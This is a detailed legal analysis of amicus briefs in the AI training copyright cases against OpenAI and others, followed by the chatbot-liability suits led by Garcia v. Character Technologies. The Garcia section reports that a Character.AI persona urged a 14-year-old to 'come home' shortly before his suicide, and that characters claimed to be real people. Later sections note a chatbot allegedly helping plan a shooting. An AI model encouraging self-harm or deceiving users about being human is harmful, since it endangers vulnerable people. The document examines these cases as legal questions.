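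Both sides asked for summary judgment on September 4. According to the Authors Guild, the authors want Stein to rule that the companies infringed copyright by pirating books and by copying them for training. In its motion in the book cases, OpenAI (2026) devotes one part to how it turns training data into new products and another to how it prevents "regurgitation", in which a model reproduces text it was trained on.

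Stein required amici to ask for permission to file and limited their briefs to 6,000 words. Albanese counted 52 briefs at the October 30 deadline: 26 for the plaintiffs, 18 for the defendants and eight for neither. The 56 that Stein accepted a week later included three more for the plaintiffs and one more for the defendants. These four were probably filed late or missed in the first count. Hendrix reported on November 11 that Stein had not yet taken up fair use, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December.

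OpenAI also used the briefs for publicity. On October 30 it published excerpts from 20 supportive briefs in a post titled "Fair use benefits everyone" and accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". Rijo notes that the post mentions none of the briefs supporting the news organizations.

### Rehearsals in California

Many of the same groups had already argued these points in two cases in northern California. In *Concord*, the music publishers' suit against Anthropic, the Authors Guild and three publishers' groups filed on March 30, 2026. Anthropic's supporters filed four weeks later, so they could reply to the other side's amici by name. For example, the EFF objects in its brief to the publishers' complaint about AI-generated summaries, saying that blind people often find these summaries easier to use than ordinary websites. By October the American Council of the Blind had joined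 the library associations' brief in the OpenAI case.

In *Mosaic*, authors allege that Mosaic and its co-defendant Databricks downloaded datasets containing pirated books, according to the Association of American Publishers' *Book, News, and Journal Publishers File Amicus Brief*. Because of this allegation, EFF and Chamber of Progress put the source of the training copies first in their *Mosaic* brief, though EFF's earlier *Concord* brief had no section on it. They reused the *Concord* brief's story about portrait painters who feared the camera and then found that it revived interest in their work.

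Judge Breyer scheduled the *Mosaic* hearing for October 30, the day amicus briefs were due in New York. Two of the briefs in the OpenAI case, from Matthew Sag and the Copyright Alliance, list the court decisions they cite, and neither includes a fair use ruling from *Concord* or *Mosaic*. The California judges had probably not ruled by then, so nobody yet knew which arguments would persuade them.

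### Is training transformative?

OpenAI's supporters describe training as a kind of analysis. In an excerpt that Rijo quotes, CCIA calls it "among the most clearly transformative uses a court has been asked to evaluate", because nobody consumes or distributes the copies. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) connects training to two decades of rulings on search engines, plagiarism detectors and similar tools. On this reading, copying is fair if it does not communicate the author's expression to a new audience and does no significant harm to the author's market.

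The Copyright Alliance replies that training serves no transformative purpose, and that such a purpose would not settle the case anyway. It cites *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), a Second Circuit decision that Stein has to follow. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts continuously and let customers search for and watch clips. The Second Circuit found this somewhat transformative but still not fair use, because TVEyes was taking licensing revenue that Fox could have earned. The precedent seems more useful against a chatbot that displays news articles than against training, since TVEyes's customers watched Fox's own footage.

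A harder issue is whether Stein may consider ChatGPT's output when he decides whether OpenAI trained it lawfully. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), the government's equivalent of an amicus brief, argues that he should keep the two apart. The department filed it on September 1 (Albanese's date of September 4 is wrong). The statement relies on the Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision, which tells judges to examine the specific use that the plaintiff objects to. The Copyright Alliance also relies on *Warhol*, but to argue that the older decisions OpenAI cites have lost much of their force. In *Kadrey*, it had also used *Warhol* to argue, contrary to the government's view, that a court must look past training to what the model produces.

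Suppose OpenAI copies a Times article for training, and ChatGPT later reproduces four paragraphs of it for a user. Under the government's approach, Stein would judge each copy separately. He could find the training copy fair and the output infringing, and any remedy would then cover only the output. If outputs count in judging the training copy, the four paragraphs are also evidence of why OpenAI made that copy.

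Sag agrees with most of the government's filing but finds this part "a little bit too categorical". In a commentary on the filing, he imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces close imitations of them. He thinks it would be very artificial to say that a judge could learn nothing from those imitations about the copying behind them. But he does not think a plaintiff proves much by using unusual prompts to extract a few passages from a general model, and in his brief he asks Stein to look at outputs under realistic conditions.

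Sag's approach seems better than either extreme. It makes the answer depend on how often ChatGPT reproduces protected text in ordinary use, which the parties, unlike amici, can prove with evidence.

### Does competition from AI output count as harm?

At least 44 of the 56 briefs address market dilution, the theory of harm that Judge Chhabria set out in *Kadrey*. The count comes from Chamber of Progress, which filed one of the briefs for the defendants. Kang used the count to match the briefs against each other. The publishers warned of losing revenue "to the flood of AI-generated books" built on their own books. Unions representing actors and screenwriters quoted an early OpenAI employee's prediction that better models would make genre novelists more worried about "substituting for them on Amazon".

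Authors Alliance answered that this is "ordinary competition". EFF gave the example of a reader who buys an AI-assisted romance instead of one of Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* novels. If the new book copies nothing protected, Quinn has no right to keep it off the market.

The publishers object to the copying done to train the model, so they don't need to show that Quinn could sue over that book, and she probably couldn't. The fourth fair use factor is how that copying affects the market for her work. The two sides disagree about whether the harm has to come from an output that contains some of her protected expression. Authors Alliance, EFF and the government think it does, because copyright has never protected authors from competition. The publishers and unions think it is enough that the model competes so well because it learned from her books.

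In *Concord*, the music publishers described how dilution could work. Streaming services divide royalties partly by each song's share of total plays. In a simplified version, a service has $1,000 to divide among 1,000 plays, and one publisher's songs account for 100 of them, so the publisher earns $100. If listeners then play AI-generated songs another 250 times and the pool stays at $1,000, the publisher's earnings fall to $80, even though people play its songs as often as before.

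EFF objected that this harm comes from Claude's users and streaming services, while the use at issue is Anthropic's copying of lyrics. It also argued that a song in a similar style is not a substitute in the legal sense, and that Congress should decide whether to change the law. The first objection is the weakest of the three, because a developer that charges people to write songs with its model bears some responsibility for those songs. The second is much stronger, because if royalties lost to a song that copies nothing count as harm, it is hard to see why royalties lost to a human imitator should not.

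The US Department of Justice made a similar comparison with human learning. As a teenager, Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to see how the sentences worked, and she later competed with him for readers. The department argued that under Chhabria's reasoning she would have owed him money every time she published. That overstates the theory, because Chhabria would count dilution only where it substantially harms the market, and one young writer couldn't flood the market for fiction. He had already rejected much the same comparison, with schoolchildren, because of the difference in scale.

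A better objection is that dilution has no obvious limit. Authors Alliance warns that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it." A publisher could try the same argument against any new tool that makes writing cheaper, if somebody copied books to build it.

The government also complained that Chhabria adopted the theory "without the benefit of briefing". Stein has plenty of briefing but less evidence. In October he struck a study suggesting that AI-generated books were displacing human-written ones. Albanese reports that OpenAI's lawyers had accused the study's author of failing to disclose a conflict over funding. The author denies it, but the plaintiffs did not oppose striking the study. The 44 briefs cannot supply the missing evidence, so Stein could accept dilution in principle and still rule for OpenAI because the plaintiffs have not proved it, as Chhabria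 did for Meta.

Sag has moved slightly on this question. In a 2024 article, he argued that "indirect substitution", a term Chhabria later borrowed, should not count. In his brief, Sag still rejects market dilution as a speculative, collective harm that is poorly suited to individual copyright claims, but he accepts that indirect substitution of an author's expression may count "in appropriate circumstances". That could give Stein a position between Chhabria's theory and the government's.

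### Is a lost licence fee harm?

The most discussed subject, ahead of dilution, was whether authors lose money when a developer trains on their work without buying a licence. The publishers and the licensing company CCC told Stein that fair use should not excuse copying where licensing is "practical, beneficial, and commercially reasonable". The Copyright Alliance listed deals with OpenAI, Amazon and other AI companies, including those signed by the Associated Press, Axel Springer and the Times itself.

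In *Concord*, EFF had already repeated the objection from *Kadrey* that counting lost licensing fees as market harm is circular, since a developer owes a fee only if its copying is not fair use. In 2025, both San Francisco judges refused to count such fees.

Stein's position is different because he must follow Second Circuit precedents, which support both sides. In *Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit counted the fees that journal publishers lost when an oil company photocopied articles for its scientists, because the Copyright Clearance Center, now CCC, already ran a workable market for such licences. CCC can therefore make much the same argument here that succeeded in 1994. The Copyright Alliance cites *Texaco*, while Sag cites *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), in which the same court held that an owner cannot claim lost fees for a transformative use. A publisher had reproduced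 concert posters at a small size in an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead, and the posters' owner could not block this just by offering to sell a licence.

The two rulings are compatible because Texaco's scientists used the articles for their ordinary purpose, while the history of the band used the posters for a new one. Stein's answer on licence fees will therefore depend heavily on whether he finds training transformative. The publishers' list of deals will be some of their best evidence if he doesn't, but much less useful under *Bill Graham* if he does.

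The amici also disagree about what the deals prove. Sag thinks developers sign many of these deals to get material they could not otherwise obtain or to avoid a lawsuit, and that such deals do not show that a general market for training rights exists. The government notes that publishers could keep selling access to paywalled and up-to-the-minute articles even if training is fair use. Both points seem right, but a company may pay for access and training rights in the same contract, and an outsider usually cannot tell how much it paid for each.

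Nobody could find and pay the owners of all the pages in Common Crawl, a free web archive that holds more than 9.5 petabytes of data. EFF cites a study finding that at least 64% of the language models published between 2019 and 2023 used the archive. Sag points out that the music industry's collecting societies manage millions of rights, but that this approach would not scale to billions. The publishers could answer that OpenAI knows how to reach the Times. That makes a licence from the Times practical, but it does not explain why the owners of billions of other pages, most of them also under copyright, should get nothing.

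EFF and the government predict that a duty to buy licences would leave AI to the few companies rich enough to pay, though the government takes no position on whether licensing everything would be feasible. That prediction is an odd argument to make on behalf of OpenAI and Microsoft, which are among the companies that could best afford licences. EFF has held this view for years and is mainly concerned about researchers and start-ups.

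### Does it matter where the copies came from?

The authors accuse OpenAI of downloading pirated books, as Anthropic and Meta had. The Copyright Alliance wants this to weigh heavily against fair use. It cites *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004), in which a critic had quoted from a secret training manual that he got from someone who had promised to keep it confidential. The Second Circuit held that bad faith counts against a defendant, but it still thought the critic was likely to win. *NXIVM* therefore supports giving piracy some weight, but not necessarily a lot.

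EFF and Chamber of Progress argued in *Mosaic* that the source of a copy should not decide fair use. Judge Alsup doubted in *Bartz* that downloading from a pirate site could ever be fair, but he wrote that he did not need to decide the case on that basis. The two groups called his doubts dicta and preferred Judge Chhabria's view that a download for a transformative purpose shares that purpose. The Supreme Court gave their position some support in *Google v. Oracle*, where it was sceptical that bad faith belongs in fair use analysis.

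EFF and Chamber of Progress add that many open datasets contain unlicensed copyrighted pages, so a rule about data sources would affect researchers as well as large companies. This is a good reason not to require a licence for every item in a dataset, but it is less persuasive about piracy. A judge can distinguish a web page its owner posted for anyone to read from a novel on a site that exists to give away stolen copies.

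Sag again takes a middle position. Unlike Alsup, he does not think the download is a separate use that needs its own justification. But he accepts that a lack of lawful access may matter to the fourth factor, since a company that downloads a pirated novel has avoided buying a copy. On that view OpenAI might owe the price of a book, which is far less than authors would expect for a training licence. The government lists data collection as a separate stage that may raise its own copyright questions, but then discusses only training.

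### Filers who did not take the expected side

EFF worried that licence fees would protect the largest AI companies, but the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, supported the news organizations. Kang summarizes its argument as a claim that OpenAI's unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem. A company that takes its rivals' most expensive input for free has an advantage over both the publishers and any AI developer that pays. The economist Joseph Stiglitz also joined a brief for the plaintiffs. Briefs on both sides therefore make arguments about competition, and which argument is better depends partly on whether the threat to small companies comes from having to pay or from rivals who don't.

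The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither party. It thinks that training was probably fair use but that retrieval-augmented generation probably is not (Rijo, 2026, *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*). In retrieval-augmented generation, ChatGPT searches the web while answering a question, copies passages from the pages it finds into the prompt, and writes its answer from them. If this is not fair use, OpenAI would have to follow each site's licence. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse an article for free if they credit it and share the result on the same terms.

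Wikimedia sided with OpenAI on scraping, the automatic copying of web pages, arguing that it should not count as a "use" under copyright law. The foundation relies on free copying for its own work and on credit to bring readers and volunteers to Wikipedia. Few other amici have interests on both sides, and its brief is one of the few that would require OpenAI to change its product but not to pay for training. One of the three reasons it gave the court for considering the brief was that neither party had explored retrieval deeply, although Rijo questions that. *The Wikimedia Foundation weighs in on the NYT's case against OpenAI* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the foundation warned that an extreme ruling for either side could threaten the open web.

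Three Democratic members of the House, Jamie Raskin, Jerrold Nadler and Hank Johnson, also filed. Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, complains in *Ranking Member Raskin's Opening Statement at Subcommittee Hearing on Protecting Creators* (2026) that AI companies use creators' work without consent or compensation, so he at least is unlikely to have wanted a broad win for OpenAI. Former Senator Rick Santorum and former Representative Rick Boucher filed together for the defendants.

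Judge Posner would probably have rejected the brief from the three sitting members of Congress, as he rejected briefs from the leaders of the Illinois legislature in 2003. Legislators can change a statute if they dislike how courts read it. But Raskin's party was in the minority in the House and could not pass a bill alone, so filing a brief was easier. Stein can learn from it what three members think the Copyright Act should mean, but that is not evidence of what Congress meant when it passed the act in 1976.

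Sag filed for Meta in *Kadrey* and for Ross in the Third Circuit, but for neither party here. The change is smaller than it looks, because Sag argues that training was "highly transformative" and rejects most of the plaintiffs' theories of harm, and OpenAI included his brief among its 20 excerpts. His concessions on lawful access and indirect substitution do fit a filing for neither party, since a brief for OpenAI would probably have left them out. Two other well-known copyright professors, Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman, also filed for neither side.

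The label can also hide support for the plaintiffs. The Human Consent Foundation and the talent agency CAA, joined by the actor Cate Blanchett and the director Steven Soderbergh, filed a brief that asked for no particular outcome but argued that training licences are workable. Hendrix notes that this argument favours the plaintiffs. The tally of 29, 19 and eight is therefore a rough guide to what the amici want.

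### How the government came to file

Bloomberg Government reports that in October 2025 Chamber of Progress requested a presidential order on the copyright suits. The request was a public comment to the White House science office, which had asked for ideas on AI innovation. Pedigo replied for Digital Content Next on November 6, calling the request a "blank check" for big technology companies. A year later, both groups filed briefs in the OpenAI case.

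The Justice Department's filing of September 2026 appears to be the government's first in the AI training cases, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The department did not need Stein's permission to file. It submitted the brief three days before the parties' summary judgment motions, so its lawyers had not seen the evidence in those motions when they wrote it.

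Much of the filing is ordinary copyright argument. The department argues that training teaches a model the statistical patterns of language, a different purpose from informing or entertaining a reader, and that training by itself shows the public nothing. It compares this with *Google v. Oracle*, where Google copied code exactly but used it to help programmers build something new. It also argues that the fourth fair use factor includes the public benefits of copying, and that these far outweigh any harm from competition.

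The rest concerns policy. The US Department of Justice argues that a licensing requirement would weaken national security and help foreign competitors that do not respect American copyright. It also describes licence fees as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies", and praises an independent writer who used a language model to criticize the Times's reporting. These passages are not very helpful to a judge, because the four factors do not include whether the Times deserves a subsidy, and the hostility may make the legal argument look less neutral. Sag, who welcomed the filing as "a huge victory for OpenAI", would be surprised if a court cited the filing's policy arguments as the reason for a ruling, though they might have some influence without being cited.

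The filing also contradicts another part of the federal government, the Copyright Office, whose May 2025 report treated training as a question that depends on the facts of each case. The law firm Lowenstein compares the two positions.

| Issue | Copyright Office, May 2025 | Justice Department, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on copyrighted text | Sometimes fair, depending on the facts | Generally fair, if considered separately from outputs |
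| Pirated sources | Count against fair use, especially if the outputs compete with the works and licences are available | A separate issue from training |
| Competition from AI output | Can count as harm through market dilution | Counts only if the output substitutes for protected expression |
| Licensing | Existing and likely markets matter, and collective licensing may help | A matter for companies and Congress, not for courts to require |

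The Justice Department dealt with the conflict in a footnote, calling the office's reasoning on dilution "threadbare" and telling Stein that he owed it no deference. It also mentioned that the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, was challenging her removal, but not that the Supreme Court had refused in June to remove her while the case continues. Stein therefore has conflicting views from the government's copyright specialists and its litigators. He can consider either seriously but doesn't have to follow it.

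The filing gave Chamber of Progress part of what it had asked for, but that doesn't show that the request led to the filing. The administration already favoured AI companies. The department's statement relies on an executive order of January 2025, nine months before the request, and on a March 2026 policy framework in which the White House declared that training does not violate copyright law. It cites no order like the one Chamber of Progress wanted. It also doesn't address certifying large classes, one of the group's main concerns, although a footnote warns against "massive liability" based on a few unusual outputs. Other groups had also lobbied the White House. AI Progress, which listed OpenAI as a member, had sent comments on training data in March 2025.

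Proving influence would require letters, meeting records or drafts, like the Aeolian contracts that Congress had on file in 1909. The only outside influence that is easy to trace in the department's filing is an article by the law professor Edward Lee, which the department quotes to support its claim that a genre is an idea nobody can own. Lee, who runs the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, also filed a brief in the case with Professor Rebecca Tushnet. Stein may therefore read Lee's argument in both that brief and the department's filing, where it carries the authority of the United States.

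It is unclear how much that authority matters in a trial court. Studies that find the federal government unusually successful as an amicus mostly concern the Solicitor General, who argues before the same nine justices every year and has a reputation with them to protect, but the Associate Attorney General's office signed this filing. Ross cited the filing to the Third Circuit in September and lost anyway, though its search tool was not the kind of model the government was defending.

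## Chatbot speech and liability for harm, 2024 to 2026

Unlike the copyright suits, which are mostly about what developers may copy into a model, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a chatbot's messages to a 14-year-old boy who killed himself. His mother claimed that the app was a defective product, and its maker replied that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead without deciding whether those words are speech. Free speech and technology groups wanted an appeals court to decide that question immediately, but the judge rejected their briefs and refused to allow the appeal.

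### A product claim and a speech defence

Judge Anne Conway's *Order* (2025) for the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarizes the allegations, which she had to assume were true at that stage. Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app offers chatbots, called characters, that imitate celebrities, fictional people and others, and it was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He became withdrawn and did worse at school. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024, Sewell suggested to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen that he could come home to her right then. The character urged him to, and he died soon afterwards.

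His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. The defendants included Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had developed a chatbot model at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety policies. They left to start Character Technologies, and Google later supplied the company with cloud computing. In August 2024 Google rehired them as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license the start-up's model.

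Garcia relied partly on negligence and partly on strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. She complained about both what the characters told her son and how the company had designed the app. The app did not check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content. Characters displayed dots as if they were typing, and many insisted that they were real people.

The defendants filed motions to dismiss, which ask the judge to end a case before the parties exchange evidence because the plaintiff would lose even if everything she alleged were true. *Free speech or culpable conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, quotes Character Technologies' main argument that courts had consistently dismissed negligence and product claims against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company added that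 a win for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive the chatbots' messages. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), Garcia answered that predictive text is not speech, and that the First Amendment would not protect output this harmful even if it were.

### The youth groups ask the judge to wait

On March 31, 2025, the youth organizations Encode, Design It For Us and the Young People's Alliance filed the only amicus brief that Conway's order mentions. Five students at a University of Colorado law clinic drafted it.

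Grigic's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case* summarizes the brief's arguments. The brief argues that a language model produces text by statistical methods, so its output lacks the human intent that makes words speech. It adds that copyright law already denies protection to works that no human made, and that the First Amendment should do the same. In any case, it argues, a judge could not settle the question without evidence. Encode's *Youth Advocacy Organizations File Brief in Case of First Impression Supporting Mother* (2025) also stresses the need for evidence. The groups wanted the case to reach discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence, so that the court could find out how the technology works, who controls it and what harm it does.

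The copyright comparison is weak because a text can lack copyright and still have First Amendment protection. A judge's opinion has no copyright, but a government could not ban people from reading it. The request for evidence was much easier to grant because it did not require Conway to decide anything new.

### "Not prepared to hold"

Conway ruled on May 21, 2025. She dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and allowed the others to continue.

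On speech, Conway first accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' rights. She compared the company to a beer seller that the Supreme Court had once let rely on the rights of young men whom a state law stopped from buying beer. But the users' rights mattered only if the chatbot's output was speech, and "at this stage" she was "not prepared to hold" that it was.

The company had argued mostly by analogy. It said that the First Amendment protects video games, and that talking to a chatbot character resembles talking to a computer-controlled figure in a game. Conway replied that the Supreme Court protected games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and interaction, and that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) do the same.

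The decision left open whether the First Amendment protects the output of generative AI. NetChoice later overstated the decision by describing it as a ruling that such output is not protected.

Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, but a Florida court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as one when an injured plaintiff blamed the app's design for distracting a driver. Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not to the extent that they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

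The lack of an age check is clearly design and a character's declaration of love is clearly expression, but making characters imitate human typing is harder to classify because it is a design choice that works by giving the user a message. Conway listed human mannerisms among the design complaints. In *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, decided a month earlier, a federal judge in Illinois had been much less willing to separate a game's features from its content. He compared this separation to claiming that an order banning cliffhanger chapter endings would not affect what a book says.

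The youth groups got the delay they wanted, but it is hard to tell whether their brief helped. Conway did not cite it in her discussion of speech. She supported her decision to wait with a recent ruling from her own court, which had refused to dismiss a claim "in its infancy" when earlier decisions conflicted. She also called Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* "instructive". The groups had cited that concurrence to show that new technologies require a close look at the facts, but Conway used a different passage, and she could easily have found such a prominent case without them.

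### Justice Barrett's question

In *Moody* (2024), NetChoice and CCIA challenged Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms remove and rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for more analysis. The majority also said that a platform can engage in expression when it compiles other people's posts into a feed.

Barrett agreed but wrote separately about algorithms. She wrote that if a platform designs an algorithm to delete every post that supports a particular position, the algorithm carries out a human choice, which the First Amendment protects. The result might be different for a feed that only shows users what an algorithm predicts they will like, or for an AI tool that is told to remove "hateful" posts and uses a language model to decide which posts are hateful. Barrett asked whether any human being would then have made an expressive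 choice, but she did not answer. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the last two examples than the first.

FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) objected that Barrett had written only for herself, had discussed facts that were not before the Court, and had said only that the answer "might" differ. FIRE also denied that developers hand decisions over to a model, arguing that they choose its training material and train it to produce the output they want.

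AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) raised a different problem. Barrett was discussing whether to show or remove other people's posts, while a chatbot produces new words. Conway had also just accepted that the rights at stake belonged to the users who received the words, so it was odd to ask whether a human editor had made a choice.

Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represented Garcia, described Barrett's concurrence as sceptical about protecting algorithmic output when no human intervenes, though her text is more tentative than that.

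FIRE was right that the concurrence is not binding, but that does not show that Conway misused it. She cited it to explain why she would not decide yet, and a justice's unanswered question is reasonable evidence that the law is unsettled. AEI's objection is stronger. If people have a right to receive words regardless of who or what produced them, the amount of human choice behind the words should not matter, and Conway did not explain why it did.

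### The case for treating output as speech

In June 2025, Character Technologies and Google asked Conway to certify her order for an interlocutory appeal. FIRE filed a brief supporting the request, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) filed another with EFF. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress filed two, one for each company.

The Center for Democracy & Technology and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) gives the most detailed account of how chatbot output could be speech. The two groups took no position on who should win the case. They argued that human expression enters a chatbot's output through its developers and users, and that people also have a right to receive that output.

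Developers have always shaped what chatbots say. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote rules for the replies of ELIZA, an early chatbot, so that a user who mentioned "my mother" got a question about other relatives. Modern developers choose the training text, pay people to rate draft answers, and write instructions on tone and forbidden topics. If a company told its raters to reward answers critical of abortion, its chatbot would end up promoting that view. CDT and EFF compared these choices to a cable company's selection of channels, which can be expressive even though the company does not control every word it carries.

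Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, rejects this. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), he says that a developer sets rough parameters and then the chatbot is "on its own". Much depends on how closely a particular reply follows from a developer's decision. An instruction never to discuss elections is an editorial choice, but it is harder to find one in a chatbot's reply to a distressed boy when nobody at the company planned or read that reply.

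Both sides have trouble being consistent. FIRE pointed out that Garcia's own complaint said the defendants program and control all the characters, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no human intention lies behind the output. For the companies, the more a reply counts as the developer's own expression, the harder it is for the developer to deny responsibility for it. FIRE acknowledged in a footnote that Character Technologies had raised only its users' rights, and this difficulty may be one reason why. The argument for developers' rights came largely from the amici.

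Users also shape the output. If someone asks for a polite email about a neighbour's loud music, the message is mainly the user's, and the chatbot is a writing tool. CDT and EFF extended this point to users who direct a chatbot unintentionally. Their example was a journalist whose prompts led Microsoft's chatbot to confess to secret, destructive desires. He was astonished because he had not realized that it was following his prompts.

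This example seems to hurt their argument, because it is a stretch to call a statement the user's own expression when the user neither intended nor recognized it. Conway also noted in the order Garcia's allegation that even characters designed by users depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. FIRE and AEI both compared chatbots to books that let readers choose what happens next. Such a book is speech, but the author still wrote the words, so the comparison does not make Sewell the author of what the character told him.

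An argument based on the right to receive information doesn't require a human author. In a 1965 case about foreign propaganda, Justice William Brennan thought it unnecessary to decide whether a foreign government had a right to send it, because Americans had a right to receive it. EFF concludes that users have a right to receive the information chatbots provide, even if nobody had a right to say it.

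Conway answered that something has to be speech before anyone can have a First Amendment right to receive it. CDT and EFF replied that the listener's right covers information generally, whether or not it is "expressive". This is probably their best argument, and the one an appeals court most needed to consider. Bergman objects more narrowly that no child has a constitutional right to "sexual grooming by a mechanistic predator".

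Even if the output is speech, the company does not automatically win. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Government that threats and incitement are speech too, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. CDT and EFF agreed that their position would not rule out liability.

FIRE wanted stronger protection and cited a 1979 case in which a federal court in Florida refused to hold television networks responsible after violent programmes allegedly led a minor to commit similar acts. The law professor Eugene Volokh made the same argument about *Romeo and Juliet*, which romanticizes teenage suicide. He does not think a jury should decide whether Shakespeare was unreasonable to write it. But Shakespeare wrote for a general audience, while the Daenerys character was answering one boy about his own life. A court could protect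 the play and still let a jury consider whether a company should have stopped the conversation.

FIRE was more persuasive about the consequences of ruling that chatbot output is never speech. People have sued AI developers for libel over false statements by chatbots, and something that is not speech cannot be libel. Such a ruling would also let governments ban chatbots from criticizing them. These are good reasons against such a ruling, but Conway had not made one.

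### Why the appeal failed

FIRE warned that early rulings on a new technology can become the default for decades, citing *Zeran*, the 1997 decision on Section 230. FIRE thinks *Zeran* was decided correctly but feared that a mistaken ruling in *Garcia* would be just as influential. The comparison is imperfect because *Zeran* was an appeals court's firm interpretation of a statute, while Conway was a trial judge who had declined to decide. An early appeal would have been more likely than her ruling to set a lasting default, and the appeals judges would have had to rule without any evidence about how Character.AI worked.

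The five-page brief for Google was mainly about accomplice liability, not speech. Conway had allowed a claim that Google aided and abetted the harm by supplying computing power that met Character Technologies' "specific needs". NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025) argued that this conflicted with *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling that providing ordinary services does not make a platform an accomplice. Every cloud customer picks the tools it needs, so the same reasoning could expose Microsoft's cloud business or the payments company Stripe to liability. This concern is fair, but the groups did not address the other half of Conway's reasoning, which relied on Garcia's allegation that Google knew from its own research that the underlying model was dangerous. A payments company would rarely know anything similar about its customers' products.

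On July 8, Conway refused four requests to file amicus briefs, presumably these four. She found such briefs unhelpful in deciding whether to allow an appeal, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). Garcia's side responded to the claim that the case was important by telling Conway that the speech questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential" but that answering them early would do little to move the case forward, as Mealey's *Family* (2025) reports.

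Conway then refused to allow the immediate appeal itself. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the court could not review her ruling without analysing Garcia's factual allegations. FIRE had argued the opposite, saying that the issue was a "pure, abstract" question of law and that an answer either way would shorten the case.

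The amici spent most of their space on how much the question mattered to everyone else. The statute on interlocutory appeals sets conditions about the law and the progress of the case itself, and the parties had already covered both. Importance to outsiders is not one of those conditions, though it can help persuade the Supreme Court to take a case.

The youth groups therefore did better than the coalition that followed them, though they did not get a ruling that chatbot output falls outside the First Amendment. They also had the easier task, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss has to give the plaintiff the benefit of the doubt, while a defendant seeking an interlocutory appeal has to justify an exception.

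Filing late probably hurt the free speech groups more than any weakness in their arguments. Conway complained in May that the defendants had never explained why a language model's words are speech. CDT and EFF explained this carefully in June, after she had ruled. If they had filed in March, their brief would have supplied an explanation that the companies' lawyers had left out, and Kearney and Merrill think amicus briefs are most likely to help in that situation. Conway would have had to answer a better argument, though she might still have wanted evidence and reached the same result.

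### Settlement without an answer

Garcia agreed on January 7, 2026 to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. ABC 17 News reports that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). By then, Character.AI had barred users under 18 from open-ended chats. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reports that the settlement was still pending in late February while lawyers argued over fees.

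As in *Bartz*, the settlement came before an appeals court had considered the main legal question. Plaintiffs can still cite Conway's order to show that a chatbot can be a product and that a speech defence need not end a case at the start. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, predicted that the order would encourage lawyers to bring more cases. He thought early wins like Garcia's might prove to be false hope, or lawsuits might destroy the AI industry.

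### The suits against OpenAI

By mid-October 2025, families had filed six suits against Character.AI and OpenAI over harm to teenagers, by Bloomberg Government's count. More followed, including one that a Canadian mother filed in a California state court over her daughter's death, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discuss suicide with it each week, according to JURIST, so a rule on how chatbots must respond would affect many conversations.

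The suits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University raise a harder question because the victims were not the chatbot's users. The widow of a man killed in the attack claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has told the court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

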